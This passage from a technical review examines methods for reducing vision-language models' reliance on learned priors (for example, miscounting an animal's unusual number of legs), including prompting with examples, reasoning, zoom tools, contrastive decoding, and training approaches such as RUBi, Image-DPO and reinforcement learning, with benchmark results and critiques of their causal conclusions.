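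The difference in design is probably only part of the explanation. GPT-4.1 gained almost 16 points from two examples, while Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 gained a point or less from 16, so the model matters too. The questions also differed in difficulty. Three quarters of the VLMBias animals have five legs, and examples helped less with that count even in the newer study. Giving o4-mini the 16 balanced examples would show whether its resistance came from the prompt or the model, but neither study did this.

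Demonstrations also take more memory and time for every question, because 16 or 32 examples with images can push a prompt beyond 100,000 tokens. Someone has to prepare solved examples for the same task, including unusual cases, so the method suits a factory that asks one question about thousands of parts better than a chatbot that receives a different question each time. Results also depend on the choice of examples. When Qwen3-VL 32B counted legs, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 15 points across the ten sets of examples, though some of that variation came from randomness in the model's answers.

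Adding examples to the prompt can make small models much less accurate. With 16 examples, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5's accuracy in counting plain circles fell from 95.0% to 23.3%. The researchers suspect that the model can't handle such long prompts.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning lets a model check the image before it answers. In Vo and colleagues' data, o3 used no reasoning tokens for 36.1% of the questions, even though it could reason.

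The researchers sorted the answers of o3, o4-mini and Grok-4 by the number of reasoning tokens. Accuracy rose with length to about 40%, then fell. The bias rate kept falling as reasoning got longer, so the longest attempts more often ended in a wrong number other than the expected one. They conclude that overthinking harms accuracy.

The correlation doesn't establish that, because the models chose how long to reason. They may reason longer on questions they find hard, which they are also more likely to get wrong. Suppose a model would get 50% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones right without long reasoning, and that long reasoning adds 10 percentage points to either kind. If it reasons at length only about the hard questions, its long answers will be right 20% of the time and its short ones 50%, even though long reasoning doubled its accuracy on the hard questions.

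The same objection applies to the initial rise. VLMBias mixes subjects of very different difficulty, and reasoning models did far better on chessboards than on animals. If the models reason briefly about a horse and longer about a chessboard, accuracy will rise with length even if the extra tokens don't help. The groups with the longest reasoning are also small. For o4-mini, that group had only 13 of nearly 2,800 answers.

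Alzahrani and colleagues ran a better test, in which the questions stayed the same and only the reasoning changed. They switched reasoning on and off for two sizes each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. On altered images, reasoning raised accuracy by 3.8 points when the models chose from four options and by 4.6 points when they supplied their own number. The bias rate fell by 3.2 and 4.1 points, respectively. Reasoning therefore helps these models a little, but the comparison doesn't show whether more reasoning would eventually do harm. To find out, researchers would have to test the same questions at several token limits.

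Reasoning doesn't reliably add to the benefit of demonstrations either. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning improved the small Gemma-4 model but didn't consistently help the 31B one. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL did about as well as the ordinary version. However, the researchers allowed only 1,024 tokens, which may have been too few for the models to work through an image carefully.

### Letting the model crop and zoom

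Tools that crop and enlarge an image can give a model a closer view. Vo and colleagues compared o4-mini without tools to o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could run code to do this. On the same large images, accuracy was 23.18% without tools and 25.08% with them, a gain of 1.9 points. The paper also reports a gain of 4.83 points, but that compares large images with an average over all three sizes. The two versions ran through different services, so the tools may not be the only difference.

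One reason for the small gain is that o4-mini used its tools on only 29.66% of questions. When it used them, its average accuracy was 51.59%, 26.51 points above its overall average with tools available. Vo and colleagues take this as evidence that tools are highly effective when the model uses them.

The model selected which questions to use tools on, so those questions may differ from the rest in other ways. It may have used tools more often when it had already detected something odd, or when the picture was easy to crop. The average also gives each subject equal weight, however rarely the model used tools on it. For example, the 68.75% accuracy with tools on logos comes from only about 15 questions. To measure the effect of the tools, the researchers would have to require the model to use them on a random half of the questions.

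The animal questions show that a closer view is often not enough. The published percentages imply that o4-mini used tools on about 72 of the 182 questions and got six of those right. It got none right without tools, so the tools may well have produced the six correct answers. But in about 57 of the 72 cases, the model examined the picture with code and still gave the usual number.

### Giving every model the same close-up

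In PriVE-Tools, an extension of PriVE-Bench, Sun and colleagues prepared the views themselves and gave them to every model, instead of leaving the choice to the model. A crop enlarges the relevant part of the picture, and a zoom panel adds such an enlargement to the full picture. Neither contains text or arrows that might give away the answer. The question and the scoring stayed the same.

They also tried showing the models the original image alongside the altered one as a reference, without saying which was which. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with showing the altered image alone.

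| Model | Accuracy on altered image alone | Better of crop and zoom | Original shown too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.6% | +11.8 (zoom) | +0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | +4.5 (crop) | +7.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 27.5% | +0.5 (zoom) | +4.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30.5% | −0.7 (zoom) | +11.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 31.6% | −1.4 (zoom) | +10.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.3% | −2.2 (crop) | +9.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 39.7% | −5.2 (zoom) | −8.0 |
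| InternVL3.5-38B | 37.5% | −5.7 (crop) | +4.0 |

The two commercial models improved with a close-up, but five of the six open models did worse even with the better of the two views, the crop or the zoom panel. Averaged over all eight models, the crop lowered accuracy by 0.9 points and the zoom panel by 0.2. The figures in the table are slightly too favourable because the researchers picked the better view for each model after seeing the results.

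The effect also depended on the subject. Crops raised accuracy by 4.4 points on everyday objects, and zoom panels raised it by 5.3 points on the altered brain scans. On counting tasks, even the best view lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Magnifying the parts evidently doesn't help a model that isn't counting them or can't count them.

These results seem to conflict with the 21-point gain Vo and colleagues got by removing the background. Their edits probably helped because they removed much of what identifies the subject. A zoom panel adds evidence but leaves the whole animal in view, so it doesn't weaken the model's expectation.

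A reference image helped seven of the eight models. Average accuracy rose from 17% to 29% in counting, but for missing parts it fell from 53% to 35%, perhaps because the intact object strengthened the expectation or because the models mixed up the two pictures. The method also needs an unaltered image of the same subject. A factory may have one for each product, but a person with a photograph of a dog usually won't.

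PriVE-Tools may understate what tools can do in normal use. The prompts stated the usual fact before each question, and the researchers switched off reasoning where they could, so models had little chance to work through the enlarged view. But the test also made the task easier, because the researchers already knew where the important region was, and a model working alone would have to find it.

### Contrastive decoding

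Contrastive decoding changes how the software picks the answer from a model's scores. Leng and colleagues (2023) introduced a version for images in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. The software runs the model twice, once with the real image and once with a copy distorted by random noise. An answer that scores well even with the distorted copy probably owes its score to the prior, so the software subtracts part of that score:

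new score = (1 + α) × score with real image − α × score with distorted image

The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose we show a model a picture of a five-legged dog, the only candidate answers are "four" and "five", and α is 1. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| | "Four" | "Five" |
|---|---|---|
| Score with real image | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Score with distorted image | 4.5 | 2.0 |
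| New score | 2 × 5.0 − 4.5 = 5.5 | 2 × 4.0 − 2.0 = 6.0 |

With the real image alone, "four" leads by 1.0, which gives it a probability of 73%. After the subtraction, "five" leads by 0.5 and has a probability of 62%.

The calculation can be read in Bayesian terms. With the distorted image, "four" leads by 2.5, which approximates the prior log-odds. The real image cuts that lead to 1.0, so it contributes evidence of 1.5 in favour of "five". The method keeps the prior as it is and multiplies the evidence by 1 + α, here 2, so the new lead for "four" is 2.5 − 2 × 1.5 = −0.5. It can therefore correct a model that gives visual evidence too little weight, but not one that has extracted no evidence of the fifth leg. It also amplifies mistaken evidence. If a shadow on an ordinary dog looked like a leg and contributed the same 1.5, the method would change the model's correct answer of "four" to "five".

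For this to work, the distortion must hide the number of legs but leave the dog recognisable. If the noise hides the dog as well, the scores no longer measure what the model expects of dogs. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (Favero, Zancato and colleagues, 2024) has a similar difficulty, because it compares the scores with those the model gives without an image. The question "How many legs does this animal have?", for example, doesn't name the animal. Without the image, a model might favour "four", and subtracting those scores would do little to correct the answer "two" for a three-legged bird.

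Leng and colleagues also discard any answer whose original probability is below a set fraction of the leading answer's, by default a tenth. This stops the subtraction from promoting nonsense. In the example, "five" passes, with a probability of 27% against the leading answer's 73%. But Wang and colleagues found that, without demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 32B and Gemma-4 31B assigned probabilities close to zero to many correct leg counts on altered images. The cutoff would remove many of those answers before the subtraction could raise their probabilities.

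The method roughly doubles the computation. It also needs the model's scores for all the candidate answers, so it is easiest to use with open models. The published experiments on VLMBias, CounterCount, PriVE-Bench and the demonstration benchmark don't include it, so they don't show how much it would help with altered images. A useful test would measure accuracy on altered and unaltered images for several values of α, since a stronger correction could improve accuracy on one set while reducing it on the other.

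## Reducing the reliance by training

Unlike prompts and solved examples, training can change a model's weights. But more training of the usual kind won't help much, because the model can correctly answer nearly every question about an ordinary dog or chessboard from memory. To weaken the habit of answering from memory, developers have to reward answers that the model can get only from the image.

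### Early reweighting

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, reduced this reliance by changing how much each training example counts. During training, they added a second network that received only the question and produced a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. They multiplied the main model's scores by these numbers before calculating the loss. For a question about the colour of a banana, the second network gives "yellow" a high number. In their example, this cuts the loss on a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06 and raises the loss on a green one from 0.69 to 1.20, so the green banana changes the model more. They removed the second network after training.

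RUBi raised accuracy from 38.5% to 47.1% on VQA-CP v2, where the common answers differ between training and test. Accuracy rose from 42.9% to 68.7% on yes-or-no questions and from 12.8% to 20.3% on questions answered with a number. On all other questions it stayed at 43.2%. Some of the gain may not come from better use of the image, because a model that moves away from the usual answer to a yes-or-no question gives the other one. On the ordinary VQA v2 dataset, where the common answers are the same in training and test, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 61.2%.

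The method would also miss some of the priors that matter in modern tests, where the question often doesn't name the subject and the picture itself triggers the expectation.

### Pointing before counting

Some developers train VLMs to point, which means giving the coordinates of each object the user asks about. Even if a model knows that dogs have four legs, it has to use the photograph to find the legs' coordinates. Vo and colleagues tested three such open models on VLMBias: Moondream, with two billion parameters, and two sizes of Molmo.

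| Subject | Five commercial models | Moondream-2B | Molmo-7B | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.12% | 74.36% | 45.79% | 48.90% |
| Logos | 6.13% | 16.91% | 19.57% | 9.18% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 55.00% | 59.58% | 36.25% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 26.25% | 35.07% | 24.31% | 36.81% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26% | 1.79% | 60.71% | 53.57% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 49.75% | 54.29% | 56.06% |
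| Patterned grids | 22.44% | 0.00% | 4.46% | 13.99% |
| Average | 17.05% | 33.27% | 38.39% | 36.39% |

The three models averaged 36.02%, about twice the score of the much larger commercial models, and gave the prior answer 34.50% of the time instead of 75.70%.

Moondream pointed on every counting question, because the researchers used a function that returns only coordinates and took the number of points as the answer. The Molmo models could answer with or without pointing, and they pointed about half the time. When Molmo-72B pointed, it was right on 90.11% of the animal questions. That figure may overstate the benefit of pointing, since the model could have pointed mainly on the easier pictures.

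Comparing the two question wordings gives better evidence that pointing helps. The Molmo models pointed on 39% of the questions that began "How many" and on 63% of those that told them to count. Their accuracy rose from 29.5% to 45.3% with the second wording, while the commercial models gained only 1.2 points. The pictures were identical, so pointing probably caused most of the improvement. By contrast, telling the commercial models to locate each leg before counting had barely helped.

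Pointing helped little with logos, and all three models did worse than the commercial models on the patterned grids. Pointing may have hurt Molmo-7B on chess and xiangqi pieces, where the model scored 7.83% when it pointed and 24.31% overall. A model that points still has to tell small or crowded parts apart, and one missed or repeated point makes the total wrong.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training to point, because these models differ from the commercial ones in many other ways. For example, Kamath and colleagues found that Molmo's training captions mention counts unusually often. A tendency to mark one leg too many would also raise the scores on animals. Vo and colleagues could have checked for this with ordinary animals, but they tested only the five commercial models on unaltered pictures. The results for flags are somewhat reassuring, because those edits both add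 and remove parts.

### Preferences between images

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour one of two alternatives. For VLMs, these are usually a good and a bad answer to the same question about the same image. A model can often tell the two answers apart from the text alone, so it may learn little about using the image. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, the paper that introduced ViLP, proposes Image-DPO, which keeps the question and answer the same and pairs a good image with a corrupted one. For each pair, the loss is:

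loss = −log σ(α × [r(good image) − r(corrupted image)])

r(image) = P_new(answer | question, image) / P_old(answer | question, image)

P_old is the probability that the model gave the answer before this training, and P_new is its current probability. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the preference. (Standard DPO uses the logarithms of the two ratios.)

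Raising the answer's probability by the same factor for the good and corrupted images doesn't reduce the loss. Suppose α is 1 and the model initially gives the answer a 40% probability with either image. Both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises the probability to 50% for both images, the ratios are still equal and the loss doesn't change. If it raises the probability to 50% for the good image and lowers it to 30% for the corrupted one, the ratios are 1.25 and 0.75, and the loss falls to 0.47.

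The researchers started with pictures from standard collections. They had the VLM choose image tools, write instructions for making new pictures, and then write questions and answers about those pictures. They corrupted the pictures by blurring them, pixelating them, or editing their content. Image-DPO improved two open models, LLaVA-v1.5 and Cambrian, and did better on ViLP than other methods in which a model generates its own training data. The improvement carried over to new and stranger images, since the training pictures didn't come from ViLP.

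The model learns slightly different things from the three corruptions. An edit can make the answer wrong, so the model should prefer the original image. But a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog that almost certainly has four legs. Penalising the answer "four" for that photograph discourages the model from using its prior when the image is unclear, which is when the prior is most useful. The model also writes its own training answers, so if it gives the usual number for an unusual picture, the training will reinforce that mistake.

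### Training on text that defies common sense

Ling and colleagues reduced answers based on learned expectations without using any images in training. A VLM's language model produces the answer whether the evidence comes from a picture or a written description. If the error arises when the language model weighs evidence against expectation, training on written evidence might also improve its answers about pictures.

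The researchers first looked for signs that the model was already picking up the visual evidence it needed. Qwen3-VL-8B got 132 of 285 four-option questions about altered CDH-Bench images wrong, and 109 of those wrong answers matched what is usually true instead of what the image showed. When the researchers told it to describe the relevant detail before answering, it corrected 35 of the 132. The model had probably extracted enough from the image to answer those 35, although asking again in any other way might also have corrected some of them. The other 97 errors could still come from poor vision.

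To create the training data, the researchers took these steps:

1. They collected facts that Qwen3-VL-8B knew well, such as the usual colour of strawberries, and had another model write captions that contradicted them.
2. That model expanded each caption into a scene description of 60 to 100 words. The description avoided words such as "unusual" and took the place of an image in the prompt.
3. Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions about the scenes. The researchers dropped those it got right at the first attempt and had it try the rest several more times.
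4. If at least one new attempt was right, they kept its reasoning, paired with reasoning that led to the usual answer. If none was right, they used correct reasoning from a much larger model.

The model was fine-tuned on the correct reasoning, then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) to prefer that reasoning to reasoning that led to the usual answer. Training changed only the language model and left the vision encoder and the projection fixed.

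| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CDH-Bench, altered images, four options | 54.7% | 67.3% |
| CDH-Bench, altered images, yes or no | 53.7% | 68.0% |
| CAIT, scenes with reversed roles | 70.5% | 87.5% |
| VLind-Bench, altered images | 75.7% | 86.1% |
| CDH-Bench, ordinary images | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| VLind-Bench, ordinary images | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| MMBench, general questions in English | 89.2% | 89.0% |

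Training raised average accuracy on altered images from 66.8% to 80.4% and cut the bias rate from 31.5% to 18.2%. The trained model was also more accurate than the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 71.3% without this training. The training data excluded every subject in the tests, so the model can't have improved simply by memorising odd facts about them.

Every training scene defied common sense, so the model could have learned to pick the odd option without weighing the evidence. The results on ordinary images make this unlikely, since always picking the odd option would have sharply lowered those scores.

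It is less clear how much this training would help with a five-legged dog, because a written scene can state the number of legs, so the model never has to find and count them. The researchers also don't report separate CDH-Bench scores for counts, which would show whether counting improved.

Ling and colleagues also report an average of 49.7% for visual contrastive decoding on the altered images. They ran it on a seven-billion-parameter model rather than Qwen3-VL-8B, so the figure doesn't show which method works better.

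### Following the image or the prior on request

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, trained models to answer from the image or from prior knowledge, whichever the prompt specified. Their test, WhatIfVis, has 3,049 examples, many from earlier tests such as VLMBias, VLind-Bench and ViLP. Models get every question twice, once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it. For a picture of the Eiffel Tower in a desert, the model should say that the tower is surrounded by desert the first time and by a city the second.

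An example counts as correct only if the model answers correctly both when told to use the image and when told to ignore it. For the main score, an answer is correct if the model gives it a higher probability than the competing answer. Random choice would get both right 25% of the time, and a model that disregarded the instruction would score 0%. Six open models with roughly two to nine billion parameters averaged 14.7%. They were right 45.7% of the time when told to use the image and 68.9% when told to ignore it. If these results had been independent, the models would have got both right about 31% of the time. The lower score suggests that they often gave the same answer under both instructions.

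Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 1,136 examples of one kind of question, about what surrounds, feeds or characterises something. The average across all five kinds of question rose to 52.7%, although the models had no training on the other four (colour, size, count and weight). Accuracy reached 62.5% when the models were prompted to answer from the image and 88.4% when they were prompted to answer from prior knowledge, so they became better at using the image without becoming worse at recalling what is usual. The gain was smaller but still large, from 8.2% to 35.9%, when the models had to write out both answers exactly.

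The skill carried over unevenly. Scores on colour approached 80%, but the gains were smallest for count and weight, on which the models had started at 2.8% and 0.5%. A VLM's visual tokens can nevertheless contain the correct count. Li and colleagues trained an image generator on ordinary photographs to redraw pictures from the visual tokens in a VLM's last layer. Its redrawings of altered VLMBias animals had the correct unusual number of legs 93% to 98% of the time, depending on the VLM.

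That is further evidence that the vision encoder doesn't lose the extra leg, but the VLM may never have worked out the total number of legs. This would explain why learning to follow the image helps much more with colour than with counting. The models also had to answer without intermediate reasoning, which the researchers give as one reason counting remained difficult.

Li and colleagues also trained a steering vector that adjusts how much a model relies on the image or on its prior. Applying the vector without any written instruction raised the original models' average from 14.7% to 37.7%, whereas a random vector lowered it to 5.9%. Someone still has to choose the vector's setting for each question. They did not test the fine-tuned models on ordinary benchmarks, so any loss of general ability is unknown.

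### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers often reward only a correct final answer, however the model reached it. *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) warns that with such rewards, a model's explanations can become longer and more confident without relying more on the image.

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit depends on images. They trained some models without visual information and then tested them with images. A model with three billion parameters improved about half as much as it did when trained with real images, and one with seven billion improved nearly four fifths as much. Better scores after this kind of training are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to use images. Long training with real images could even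 weaken a model's ability to use them while its benchmark gains remained.

The researchers propose that training questions should be impossible to answer correctly without the image, but still easy enough to learn from. For counting legs, this rule favors a photograph of a dog with an unusual number of legs over one of an ordinary dog. To test the proposal, they added captions that gave away the answers and kept the images, the reward and the amount of training the same. The gain from training fell by nearly two thirds, which is good evidence that the choice of questions matters as well as the reward. The skill also carried over to visual tasks that the researchers built independently of the training data.

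Developers can also directly reward a model for using the image. *MIRL* (2026) splits the task into describing the image and reasoning about the description, and rewards each part separately. The reward for the description is based on mutual information, which measures how strongly the description depends on the image. A description that would be equally likely for any picture gets a low reward. But "a brown dog with four legs" depends heavily on the image even if the dog has five legs and the model took the number from a prior, so the reward could still be high. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a more precise method, in which a second model checks statements about the image during the reasoning. This could catch the wrong number of legs, unless the second model has the same prior.

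Some of the benefit of reinforcement learning seems to come from better use of information the model already has. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) reports that adjusting attention in a base model without this training reproduced part of the improvement on questions about images. If that holds for altered pictures, reinforcement learning should help more when a model overlooks visible evidence than when it can't separate or count the parts. Testing models on both altered images of familiar subjects and plain shapes with no usual number would show whether it does.

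### The cost of a weaker prior

Whether a method reduces total errors depends on how common unusual images are. Suppose training raises accuracy by 13 points on unusual images and lowers it by 0.2 points on ordinary ones, roughly as in Ling and colleagues' results for CDH-Bench. Total errors fall if more than about 1.5% of the images are unusual. The balanced demonstrations raised one model's accuracy by 32.6 points on altered animals and lowered it by 7.0 points on ordinary ones, so with those changes total errors fall only if more than about 18% of the images are altered.

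Many real anomalies are much rarer. If one patient in 500 has fused kidneys, a 13-point gain on those patients offsets a loss of only about 0.03 points on everyone else. CDH-Bench can't detect a loss that small, because it has 300 ordinary image pairs and a single answer in one question format changes the score by 0.33 points. A larger loss on ordinary images could still be acceptable where missing an anomaly is much more harmful than raising a false alarm.

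Tests on clear photographs of ordinary subjects also fail to reveal one possible side effect of training. A model trained to rely only on what is visible may say that a dog in long grass has three legs because the fourth is hidden. Researchers could measure this by asking the model about partly hidden but otherwise ordinary animals before and after training.
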